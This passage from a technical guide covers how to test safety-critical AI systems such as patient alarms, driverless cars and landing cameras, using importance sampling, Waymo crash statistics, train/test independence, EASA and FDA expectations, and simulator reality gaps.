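A team can shorten software testing by feeding the system inputs faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli showed that the testing time depends on how many inputs the system handles in operation and how long each takes to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a team would need 1.3 years to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion ten-hour missions for a system that receives one input a day. A flight control system, which receives at least ten inputs a second, would need at least 1.1 million years.

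The calculation assumes an endless supply of new inputs and a computer that can mark each answer right or wrong as fast as it produces the inputs. A hospital could run a year of patient records through its alarm in minutes, but running them again would add nothing, because the number of different patients limits how much the test can show.

A driving simulator can keep generating new traffic. Ten thousand simulated cars averaging 25 miles per hour, run at ten times real time, would cover 11 billion miles in about six months. The simulated death rate would be useful only as far as the simulation matches real roads. Nearly all of those miles would be uneventful, so most of the computing would simulate situations that any system could handle.

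### Importance sampling

Importance sampling saves that effort by drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting the result. Let f(x) be the probability that situation x comes up in real use, and g(x) the probability that the tester draws it. Let fail(x) be 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. After n runs, the estimated failure rate is:

estimate = (1 / n) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

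The fraction f / g is a weight. If the tester draws a situation 1,000 times as often as it really happens, each failure in it counts as one thousandth of a failure. The extra draws and the smaller weights cancel, so on average the estimate equals the true failure rate.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close once in 10,000 drives, and a driverless car crashes in 1% of those cases. If it never crashes otherwise, its failure rate is one in a million drives. A tester who estimates this rate by sampling ordinary drives gets a relative error of about 1 / √(n × p), where n is the number of drives and p is the failure rate. Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires about 100 million drives, with about 100 crashes among them.

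Now suppose the tester simulates only cut-ins. Each one has a weight of 1/10,000, and the car fails in 1% of runs. The relative error becomes:

√((1 − 0.01) / (n × 0.01))

The relative error falls to 10% when n is 9,900. The tester expects 99 crashes in those runs and multiplies the 1% crash rate by the weight to get an estimated real crash rate of one in a million. The shortcut reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about 10,000.

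The tester has to know how often dangerous cut-ins happen. If the estimate assumes one in 10,000 drives but the real frequency is one in 5,000, the car's failure rate is twice the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the error. Measuring the frequency to within about 10% takes around 100 observed cut-ins, or a million recorded drives. Recordings of human drivers are much easier to collect, but other drivers may behave differently around a driverless car. If it leaves a longer gap in front, for example, they may cut in more often.

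The tester also has to know in which situations the system can fail, because the method works only if g(x) is above zero in all of them. Suppose the car also crashes once in 100,000 drives for reasons unrelated to cut-ins. Its true failure rate is then 11 times the estimate, and simulating cut-ins would never reveal the additional crashes.

Adding 5,000 ordinary drives to the test would give the tester only a 5% chance of seeing the other kind of crash. To show with 95% confidence that crashes of other kinds happen less than once in a million drives, the zero-failure bound requires three million ordinary drives without a crash. Importance sampling is therefore very good for measuring a known danger, but it provides much weaker evidence that there are no others.

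A similar error can arise within the cut-ins. If the car crashes mostly when a lorry cuts in on a wet road, and the tester rarely samples that combination, a few runs with very large weights will determine the estimate. If none of those runs comes up, the estimate will be too low but look precise.

Shuo Feng and colleagues applied the idea to a real car in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and make a hostile move at the moments most likely to expose a weakness. They then corrected for the extra hostile moves by weighting the results, using records of ordinary driving. They drove the car on test tracks, adding the simulated traffic to what its sensors detected, and reported that this method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

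Another way to concentrate on dangerous situations is to reconstruct real crashes. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, simulated fatal crashes by human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. However, a set of human crashes may leave out mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

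Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one such mistake near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto a freeway, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance. More than two minutes later, a driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers reported back pain.

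### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%.

Those percentages imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The bound for three failures gives an upper limit of 2.9 serious crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 21 for human drivers, so even with so few crashes, chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

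The comparison could still be unfair, because people don't report every crash. Waymo adjusts the human figure for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported, but makes no such adjustment for serious ones. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), instead started from the companies' reports to the federal government and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

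*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, and could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

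Both comparisons leave out some harm. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that were not hit. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the crash in which a pickup truck fell from the freeway. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. In two of them, nothing touched the Waymo, and in 48, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

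The record on deaths is much weaker evidence. Waymo includes fatal crashes among the serious ones but publishes no separate count, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)*, a blog post written when Waymo was approaching 200 million miles, lists two. In one, a speeding or otherwise reckless driver hit a line of stationary cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and a third vehicle then killed him. The blogger doesn't blame the Waymo for either crash. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover. A car knocked the man into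 a Waymo.

If those two were the only fatal crashes by June, the upper limit is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Even with no fatal crashes, 271.3 million miles would have fallen just short of their 275 million. The national rate is a rough benchmark because it includes freeway driving and counts people killed, while the Waymo rate counts fatal crashes involving its cars. A closer benchmark would somewhat change how to interpret the limit, but two crashes are too few to settle how the rates compare.

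*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) is therefore right about deaths. But there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on injuries, at least on the city streets where they operate.

None of this evidence could have informed the original decision to let the cars drive without anyone at the wheel. Waymo calls it retrospective, and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether each new version is ready. The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software, which Waymo doesn't separate because smaller samples would give less certain results. The combined miles are good evidence about the service as a whole, but the newest version drove only a small share of them. If the cars reduce deaths by 80%, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing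 it, more than twice the distance it had driven by June.

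## Keeping the test data independent of training

The hospital's test on 720 deteriorating patients can show that the alarm meets its 87% requirement only if nobody used those patients' data to build the alarm. A model can match the outcomes of cases in its training data without learning anything that applies to new patients. Keeping test data separate from training is difficult because test data can influence a model even when nobody deliberately trains on them.

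### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their data into three sets. The names vary, and the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI, uses "validation" for the final test:

| Set | What it is for | Usual name in the FDA's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The algorithm fits the model to these cases | Training data |
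| Validation | Developers compare versions and choose settings, such as the alert threshold | Tuning data |
| Test | Someone measures the finished model | Test or validation data |

A team could do without a test set if it could calculate how much worse a model will do on new cases than on its training data. EASA's March 2024 concept paper gives a standard upper bound on that gap:

gap < √((d × ln(2n / d) + ln(1 / δ)) / n)

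Here n is the number of training cases, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d measures how many different patterns that type of model can fit. If d is a million and n is ten million, the bound is 55 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. EASA accepts that this is often the case for large neural networks. A test set gives a bound that doesn't depend on the model's complexity. For one model, this bound is √(ln(1 / δ) / 2n), where n is now the number of independent test cases. With 1,000 cases, it comes to 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence.

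The people who train the model should not hold the test set. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they keep test data away from developers. For the alarm, the hospital could keep the test records on its own computers and run the supplier's model there. If the supplier holds the records, the hospital has to rely on the supplier's word or access logs.

### The same patient or drive in two sets

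Suppose a patient alarm computes 100 scores during each stay, and a program randomly assigns 80% of all scores to training and 20% to testing. Almost every patient will then have scores in both sets. Randomly assigning whole admissions instead reduces the overlap, but a patient with five admissions still has a 67% chance of appearing in both sets.

Overlap between training and test data can make a system pass a test it should fail. For example, an alarm for patient deterioration might be required to detect at least 87% of deteriorations. If it detects 85% in new patients but 99% in patients it memorised during training, and 30% of the test cases come from memorised patients, its measured sensitivity is 89% and it passes. At another hospital, where every patient is new, it would detect only 85% and fall short of the requirement.

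Recorded drives have the same problem, because a camera takes many nearly identical pictures each second. With a random 80/20 split, 96% of the test pictures have an immediate neighbour in the training set.

A tester can detect this kind of leakage by separately scoring the patients who appear in both sets, or by dividing the data again by patient and retraining. A large drop in the score means that the first split leaked. The team can easily prevent leakage by assigning all the data from each patient or drive to one set before doing anything else with it.

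Grouping also affects how much evidence a test provides, because pictures from the same landing are not independent trials. If the model's correctness on such pictures has a correlation of 0.5, a thousand pictures from ten landings provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones.

### Shared hospitals and sensors

Splitting the data by patient doesn't help if the model has learned to recognise a hospital or a machine instead of a disease. The FDA gives the examples of a data set in which all the diseased cases come from one instrument, and one in which the photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, include a ruler. A model could learn to look for the ruler. If the test photographs come from the same clinic, the model can rely on the ruler there too, and its score won't reveal the problem.

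John Zech and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a model on X-rays from two institutions. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, against 1% from the other. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, the model gave the sick patient the higher score 93% of the time on held-out images from the same institutions, but only about 82% of the time at a third. Scoring images solely by the institution they came from would have achieved 86% on the combined data.

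The usual sign that a diagnostic model uses information about the site as a shortcut is a drop in performance at a new site. A tester with no outside data can instead train a second model to predict the site from the input. Zech and colleagues found that a network could do this almost perfectly. Such a result doesn't prove that the diagnostic model uses the shortcut, but it shows that the shortcut is available.

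### Choosing a version by its test score

A team can also lose independence without any test case entering the training data, if it runs many versions on the test set and keeps the best. Suppose it has 100 versions, each truly 90% accurate, and scores them on 1,000 cases. Chance alone spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

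90% + 2.51 × 0.95% = 92.4%

Suppose a team tests 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases and picks the one with the highest score. If every version has a true accuracy of 90% and their errors are independent, the chosen version is no better than the others and would score about 90% on 1,000 new cases. If release required a score of 92%, any one version would have less than a 2% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes would be about 83%.

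Real versions of a model tend to make many of the same mistakes, which reduces how much picking the best test score overstates accuracy. With a correlation of 0.75 between their results, the best score would be about 91.2%. More test cases also reduce the overstatement, and 10,000 would bring the best of 100 independent scores down to about 90.8%. The simplest solution is to choose the best version on the validation set and run only that version on the test set.

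The same thing can happen when versions are tested one at a time over months. Suppose the alarm's supplier submits 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 87%. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a test of whether its sensitivity exceeds 87%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To bring that back to 5%, the hospital would have to allow each version only a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing. This raises the number of deteriorating patients it needs from 720 to about 1,590, which is more than three years of its records.

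A score that keeps rising on the test set while performance on fresh cases stays flat is a warning sign that developers have reused the test set too often. There is some evidence that reuse does less damage in practice than in theory. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) studied a public collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared models for years. They collected new photographs by the original procedure, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. However, models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs rather than repeated use. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which model is best, but less so for a hospital testing an alarm against a fixed pass mark, because a drop of that size would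 make the alarm fail whatever the cause.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

A benchmark is a shared set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Copies of public benchmarks and their answers also appear on the web, so a developer can train a model on the test data without knowing it.

A model contaminated with test questions does better on them than on new questions of the same difficulty, and it may be able to complete them word for word. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by commissioning about 1,200 new problems to match those in a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.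 Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation.

Developers can search the training data for copies of the test questions, but a search for exact wording misses translations and paraphrases. A buyer who can't see the training data should give little weight to a score on public questions. A hospital considering a language model for triage, for example, would do better to write its own test cases.

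### What EASA expects

EASA requires separate training, validation and test sets. For safety-related applications, the test set should share no data points with the other two. EASA would apply this strictly to more critical components, but suggests it could tolerate some shared data in low-criticality ones.

EASA's definition of independence requires "a certain level of statistical independence" between the sets, in addition to having no data points in common. Two pictures taken a fraction of a second apart during one landing are different data points, so the literal rule would allow them to go into different sets, but they would not be statistically independent. It is therefore not enough for an applicant to check only for duplicate files.

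EASA says test data should ideally come from real operation, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the aircraft's normal flight. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of more detailed models, such as a model of an aircraft's structure. Their test data can come entirely from the detailed model, since that is what they are meant to approximate.

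The data must also be complete, meaning they cover the operating domain. One check divides each parameter into ranges and counts the cases in each combination of ranges. For EASA's landing camera, ten ranges each for altitude, distance, sideways deviation and time of day make 10,000 combinations. Ten pictures of each would take 100,000 pictures. Adding brightness and contrast raises the total to ten million pictures, although some combinations can't occur. EASA says judging completeness requires several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert work. Its *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, proposes a grid for choosing among them.

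The data should also be representative, containing conditions in roughly the proportions in which they occur in use. Statistical tests can compare the distribution of altitudes in the data with the expected one, but EASA warns that such checks may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. Representativeness can also conflict with coverage. A test set with equal numbers of clear and hazy landings covers haze well but overstates how common it is, so the team has to weight the results, as in importance sampling.

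EASA warns that a team may need a new test set after a failed test. This depends on what the team learned from the failure. If engineers see that the model fails on hazy runways and collect more pictures of haze for training, the old test set has shaped the new model, and a pass on it is weaker evidence. If the test failed because of a corrupted file, they can probably repair the file and rerun the test.

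### What the FDA expects

The FDA's draft puts more emphasis on where the data come from. It says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. The FDA generally considers a single site inadequate for showing that the data represent the intended patients, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Using separate sites addresses the ruler problem directly, which a ban on shared data points doesn't. The equivalent for the landing camera would be testing it at airports that supplied none of the training pictures.

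Under the draft, developers may also remove incomplete records before training, but testers should process test data only as the finished device would process real data. If testers dropped every patient without recent laboratory results, the alarm would face easier cases in testing than on the ward. Manufacturers may use synthetic data if they explain how they made it and why it is suitable.

The FDA published principles for good machine learning practice with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021. They are shorter and more general than the FDA's draft, which describes the evidence to submit. The principles call for training and test sets to be "appropriately independent", and list patients, data acquisition and sites as possible sources of dependence. An international forum of device regulators issued its own version in 2025.

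The FDA has been slow to finish that draft. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the lower-priority list. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made the final version a top priority for the following 12 months. The guidance was still a draft then, and even the final version will be a recommendation, so manufacturers can propose other ways to meet the law.

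### The cost of independent data

Sealing the test set keeps data out of training that could have improved the model, 14,400 admissions in the hospital example. Developers also can't examine the cases the model got wrong, which makes faults harder to fix. The hospital could release those cases to them, but it would then have to replace them in the test set with a new, representative sample.

Limiting the number of tests is a relatively inexpensive way to keep test data independent of training. The ImageNet competition allowed teams two submissions a week to its test server. In 2015, the organisers barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu for a year after it made at least 200 submissions in about six months.

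Limiting what developers learn from each test also helps. Suppose the hospital reports only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. When the supplier prepares a new version, all it has learned from the test is that the earlier ones failed, so the correction for 20 versions still works. If the hospital reports exact scores, the second version could depend on which of more than a thousand possible scores the first received, and the correction no longer covers every version the supplier might submit. The disadvantage of reporting only "pass" or "fail" is that an honest supplier can't tell whether it missed the passing mark by one patient or a hundred.

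Fresh data give the best protection against leakage, because cases that arise after developers have frozen the model can't have influenced it. However, the hospital would need almost a year and a half to collect data on 720 deteriorating patients, and the supplier would probably want to replace the model before then. New benchmark questions are quicker to produce, but experts have to write them, and the questions lose their value once they become public.

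Using data from outside sites avoids the wait but requires contracts, privacy reviews and conversion work. Hospitals record laboratory results under different codes and units, and a mistake in converting them can look like a fault in the model. The test also needs more patients if it must support a claim about each site separately. Data from 720 deteriorating patients across three hospitals can support a claim about the hospitals' average, but showing that the alarm exceeds 87% at each one takes about 720 patients from each, or 2,160 in all. A hospital that took no part would still need a silent trial on its own patients.

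## Simulators and test rigs, and checking them against reality

A hospital can test a patient alarm on stored records because computing a score doesn't change the patient's condition. The records stop being a fair test only once a nurse would have acted on an alert. For a driverless car, this happens immediately, because its first steering command changes what its camera sees next. Teams that build cars, robots and aircraft therefore need test environments that respond to the system's actions, and evidence that a pass there predicts a pass in real use.

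### From recordings to a closed track

The cheapest test is replay, in which engineers feed recordings from a car's sensors to the driving software and check its output. The recordings contain real glare, dirt and noise, so replay is a good test of whether the software detects pedestrians.

Replaying a recorded drive can give misleading results when the software would have acted differently from the driver. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 miles per hour braked for a parked lorry and stopped 5 metres short of it, and the software brakes half a second later. On the road, the car would travel 6.7 metres further and hit the lorry. In the replay, the gap closes as it did for the human driver, so the test shows a slightly late decision and no crash.

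Small errors also stay small in a replay, because each new frame puts the car back where the human driver had it. On the road, a car heading half a degree off course would be 0.9 metres to one side after 100 metres. A replay can't show whether the software would correct that drift or fail because its training images never showed the lane from that position. Some evidence that this matters comes from SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot-arm experiments. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI that controls robots and other machines, reports that SIMPLER tracked real results far better than offline measures did.

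In a closed-loop simulation, the software's commands move a simulated car, and the simulator computes what the sensors would detect from the new position. A late decision to brake can therefore end in a simulated crash. The other road users also have to react to the car. If they only repeat recorded paths and the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the vehicle behind may hit it, even though a real driver would have slowed down.

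Engineers then replace simulated parts with real ones, step by step:

| Environment | What is real | Faults it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing, since even the driving logic is a simplified model | Mistakes in the design |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Programming errors and bad decisions |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and some hardware, such as the car's computer | Faults of timing, memory and wiring |
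| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The moving car, though its sensor data are simulated | Unexpected responses from brakes, steering and tyres |
| Mixed reality | The car and its sensors, with simulated obstacles added to the sensor data | Errors caused by real light and sensor noise |
| Closed track | The car, the road and physical obstacles such as dummies | Errors in detecting solid objects, and effects of the road surface |

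Hardware-in-the-loop testing is slower than pure simulation because a real computer has to receive its inputs at the normal rate, so one rig provides at most 8,760 hours of testing a year. But testers can unplug a sensor or delay a message and see how the computer responds. Each run on a closed track also requires a crew, a car and suitable weather, so teams tend to save the track for the cases that matter most.

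Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, that a label such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" doesn't specify which parts are simulated. They classify six parts separately: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, its steering and brakes, and its computer. A buyer can ask a supplier to classify the same six parts for every test result.

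### One small car in four environments

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart. It can cause false alarms, which waste engineers' time, or false confidence, which can lead to injuries. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) produced both problems with one small model car.

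They drove the car around obstacles on indoor tracks, then repeated the runs in three other environments. One driving system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other located obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with light, and planned a path around them. Neither system failed on an easy course in any environment. On harder tests, these runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the road:

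| Driving system and test | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The camera network, which was trained on real images, drove a real course perfectly but failed on simulated images of it. The lidar system failed half its real runs and none of its simulated ones. When the researchers gave it the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight real runs. The fault was therefore in obstacle detection, and it did not appear in simulation because the simulator supplied ideal lidar data.

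Using the real car with simulated sensor data corrected the car's movements but not most of the wrong verdicts. Mixed reality matched the real number of failures every time. However, the samples are tiny. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Results from a model car on an indoor track are also weak evidence of how large the gap would be for a full-size car. The lidar result is still a clear warning, because the cause of the false confidence is known and could be present in any simulator with idealised sensors.

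### How many simulated failures recur

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, counted how often a simulator and a real robot agreed. A neural network steered the robot, a small rover, along a taped track using camera images. A search program looked for patches of noise that would disturb the steering as much as possible while altering less than 10% of the image.

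From 600 of these disturbances, the researchers chose 30 that had sent the simulated rover off the track and 30 that had not. They tried each one once on the real rover and compared the outcome with two simulator runs, which made 120 comparisons:

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

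When the simulated rover failed, the real one also failed 95% of the time, so an engineer looking for faults to fix can take this simulator's failures seriously. But a safety claim depends on the simulator's passes, and the real rover failed in 28 of those 59 cases (47%).

Sohail and colleagues instead summarise the misses as a recall of 67%, meaning the simulator predicted 67% of the real failures. That figure depends on their choice of equal numbers of passes and failures. In a typical run of their search, about 70% of disturbances made the simulated rover fail. With that mix, the same simulator would have a recall of about 82%, although a pass in the simulator would be no more trustworthy.

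The 47% applies to disturbances designed to cause trouble, so ordinary driving would probably produce far fewer wrong passes. The simulated track was also a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped, with tighter bends that leave a disturbed rover less room to recover. Some of the 28 misses may therefore come from the shape of the track rather than from errors in the simulated rover or camera. The simulator's results also varied between runs. It produced 61 failures over two runs of each disturbance, and because 61 is odd, at least one disturbance must have caused a failure in only one run.

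In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), a simulated robot reached its goal safely in only 40% of 429 generated tests. Engineers who knew the real robots found the failures realistic, but one said they would still retest in the real world.

Evidence on whether simulated and real tests lead to the same verdict is scarce. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 132 compared simulation with reality directly or in matched tests, but only 34 of the 235 measured a safety outcome such as collisions. Many measured how closely simulated images or paths resembled real ones, which doesn't establish that the verdicts would match.

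### A published method for judging a simulator

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, include criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains", meaning simulators and the programs around them. Suppose a carmaker wants to replace some track tests of emergency stops for pedestrians with simulated ones. Under the method in the rules' third annex, its work would go roughly like this:

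1. It states what the simulator is for and where it is valid, for example on dry roads in daylight at up to 30 miles per hour. It also lists the simulator's assumptions and known limits.
2. It assesses how much the safety decision depends on the simulated results, and how badly someone could be hurt if they were wrong.
3. It verifies the calculations. For example, it can halve the time step and check that the stopping distance barely changes. It also varies the inputs to find those that matter most, such as tyre grip.
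4. It validates the simulator against physical tests, using measures and accuracy limits that it has set for the purpose. It can start with separate models of the brakes and camera, then check them together.
5. It estimates the uncertainty from the input data, the model's parameters and its structure, works out the effect on the results, and adds a safety margin.

The carmaker must also document the simulator's versions, the origin of its data and the experience of the people who run it. The approval authority can check the work with its own tests.

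Step 1 matters because a simulator can be accurate in one condition and inaccurate in a very similar one. In the model-car study, the simulated car's turning circle was 14% too tight to the right and 45% too tight to the left. The researchers suspect that someone calibrated the simulator on right turns. A team that compared only right turns would have missed the larger error on left turns.

The same problem arises when a team moves a test method to a new field. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) propose using a search program that has found failures in automatic emergency braking to look for failures in drone navigation when an enemy jams the signals, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the program under jamming. The search program may transfer easily, but a drone team would still have to show that its simulator reproduces the effects of jamming.

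How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on the test, as engineers from several companies said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how the industry tests driving systems. A scene of plain grey boxes may be good enough for testing how a car plans its route around obstacles, but it would be useless for testing the network that has to recognise those obstacles in a camera image.

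When paired real and simulated runs disagree, the point where they first differ can show which part of the simulator is wrong. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that stalls while opening a real drawer. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation from the robot's logs and a scan. The simulated robot approaches the drawer the same way but opens it easily, so the error is most likely in the simulated drawer, not in the robot's vision or grip.

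The European method largely leaves manufacturers to justify the size of the margin, which is the hardest number to set. Regulators have not settled it for other vehicle rules either. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposal of 10 June 2026 to make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain under the UN technical regulation for automated driving. A UN workshop has since discussed letting simulated tests replace physical ones more widely. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the open issues include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

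### Adding the simulator's error to the safety claim

For a measured quantity such as stopping distance, a team can calculate the margin from paired runs. Suppose it makes 30 emergency stops on a track and repeats each one in the simulator. The real car needs 0.4 metres more than the simulated car on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a margin that covers 95% of stops, with 95% confidence, is:

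0.4 + 2.22 × 0.3 ≈ 1.1 metres

The factor of 2.22 comes from standard tables for 30 pairs. The team then counts a simulated stop as a collision if it ends less than 1.1 metres from the pedestrian.

For a result that is simply pass or fail, the team needs to know how often the real system fails where the simulated one passes:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of wrong passes

If 300 paired runs contain no wrong pass, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of wrong passes at no more than about 1%. With 300 paired drives, a team could therefore claim only that the car crashes in no more than about 1% of drives, even if it simulated a billion ordinary drives and found one crash per million. To support a rate near one in a million with ordinary drives alone, the team would need about three million pairs, which would include enough real drives to make the simulator almost unnecessary.

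Checking a simulator against reality works better for a known danger that seldom occurs. In the earlier example of dangerous cut-ins by other drivers, the car crashes in 1% of simulated cut-ins, or once per million drives. Suppose the team stages 300 varied cut-ins on a track, using soft targets, and finds none that the simulator wrongly passed. The simulator's error then adds crashes in at most 1% of cut-ins, or one more per million drives. Ignoring sampling error in the simulated runs, the team can claim that cut-ins cause at most two crashes per million drives.

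Paired runs can also correct a simulator that is known to be wrong. *Physical AI* describes a method that estimates the simulator's bias from a few pairs and applies it to a large number of simulated trials:

corrected rate = simulated rate in all runs + average of (real − simulated) in the pairs

Suppose a car fails 20% of 10,000 difficult simulated stops, and the team repeats 200 of them, chosen at random, on a track. Ten of the 200 fail only on the track and two fail only in the simulator. The track therefore produces eight more failures in 200 runs, a difference of 4 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 24%. Its standard error is about 1.8 points, compared with 3.0 for the 200 track runs alone. Without the simulator, the team would need nearly 600 track runs to match that precision.

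The gain in precision from using the simulator depends on how often its results match those from the track. If the two differed about as often as the car failed, the corrected estimate would be no more precise than one based on the track runs alone.

A high correlation between simulated and real results is not enough to support a safety claim. If a simulator overstated the success rate of every version of a robot's software by 20 percentage points, the correlation would be perfect. An engineer could rely on the simulator to choose the best version, but not to decide whether that version met a release condition. Success rates also count all failures equally. As *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes, two robots with the same success rate can differ greatly in robustness, and some of their failures may be critical.

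### Simulators learned from recordings

Some newer simulators are neural networks called world models, which learn from recordings to predict what will happen next, such as the images a car's camera will produce after a given steering command. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* discussed using them to capture richer interactions between a car, its sensors and its surroundings. The engineers also discussed 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a real scene from photographs, but said that materials, reflections and objects that change shape remain difficult.

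Networks trained on real images are most appealing for conditions that hand-built simulators handle worst. They can reproduce wet tarmac or low sun without anyone having to write equations for these conditions. However, the model-car researchers warn that image-generating methods still produce artefacts and "hallucinations", and that better images do not correct errors in how the car moves.

A world model may also share the blind spots of the system under test. Suppose a company trains both its driving software and its world model on recordings from the same cars, and those recordings contain no overturned lorries or flooded roads. The software may handle such scenes badly, and the world model may never generate them. If unrecorded kinds of scene occur in 1% of real drives and the software fails in 20% of those drives, they add one failure per 500 drives. If the simulated failure rate is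 one in 10,000 drives, the real rate would be about 21 times as high.

More simulated driving wouldn't expose this error, nor would comparing the world model with more recordings from the same cars on the same roads. The reason for keeping test data apart from training data applies to simulators too. A team can train the world model on another fleet's recordings, or add scenes from crash reports and engineers' lists of hazards. It can also train the world model without one kind of event, such as roadworks, then check the model's predictions against real recordings of that event. Poor predictions would suggest that the model can't be trusted on events that nobody has recorded.

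A second weakness of world models is in predicting what follows a bad decision. Most recordings show competent driving, so they contain little evidence of what happens when a car brakes far too late or steers towards a kerb. The model's predictions are therefore guesses when the tested software is failing, which is when the tester most needs them to be right. Hand-built simulators also have errors here, but an engineer can inspect an equation for tyre grip and test it on a skid pan.

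### The target platform

The computer running a model can affect its behaviour, as can the difference between simulated and real surroundings. Developers usually train a model on large machines, then convert it to run on the target platform, which includes the smaller computer inside the car or aircraft.

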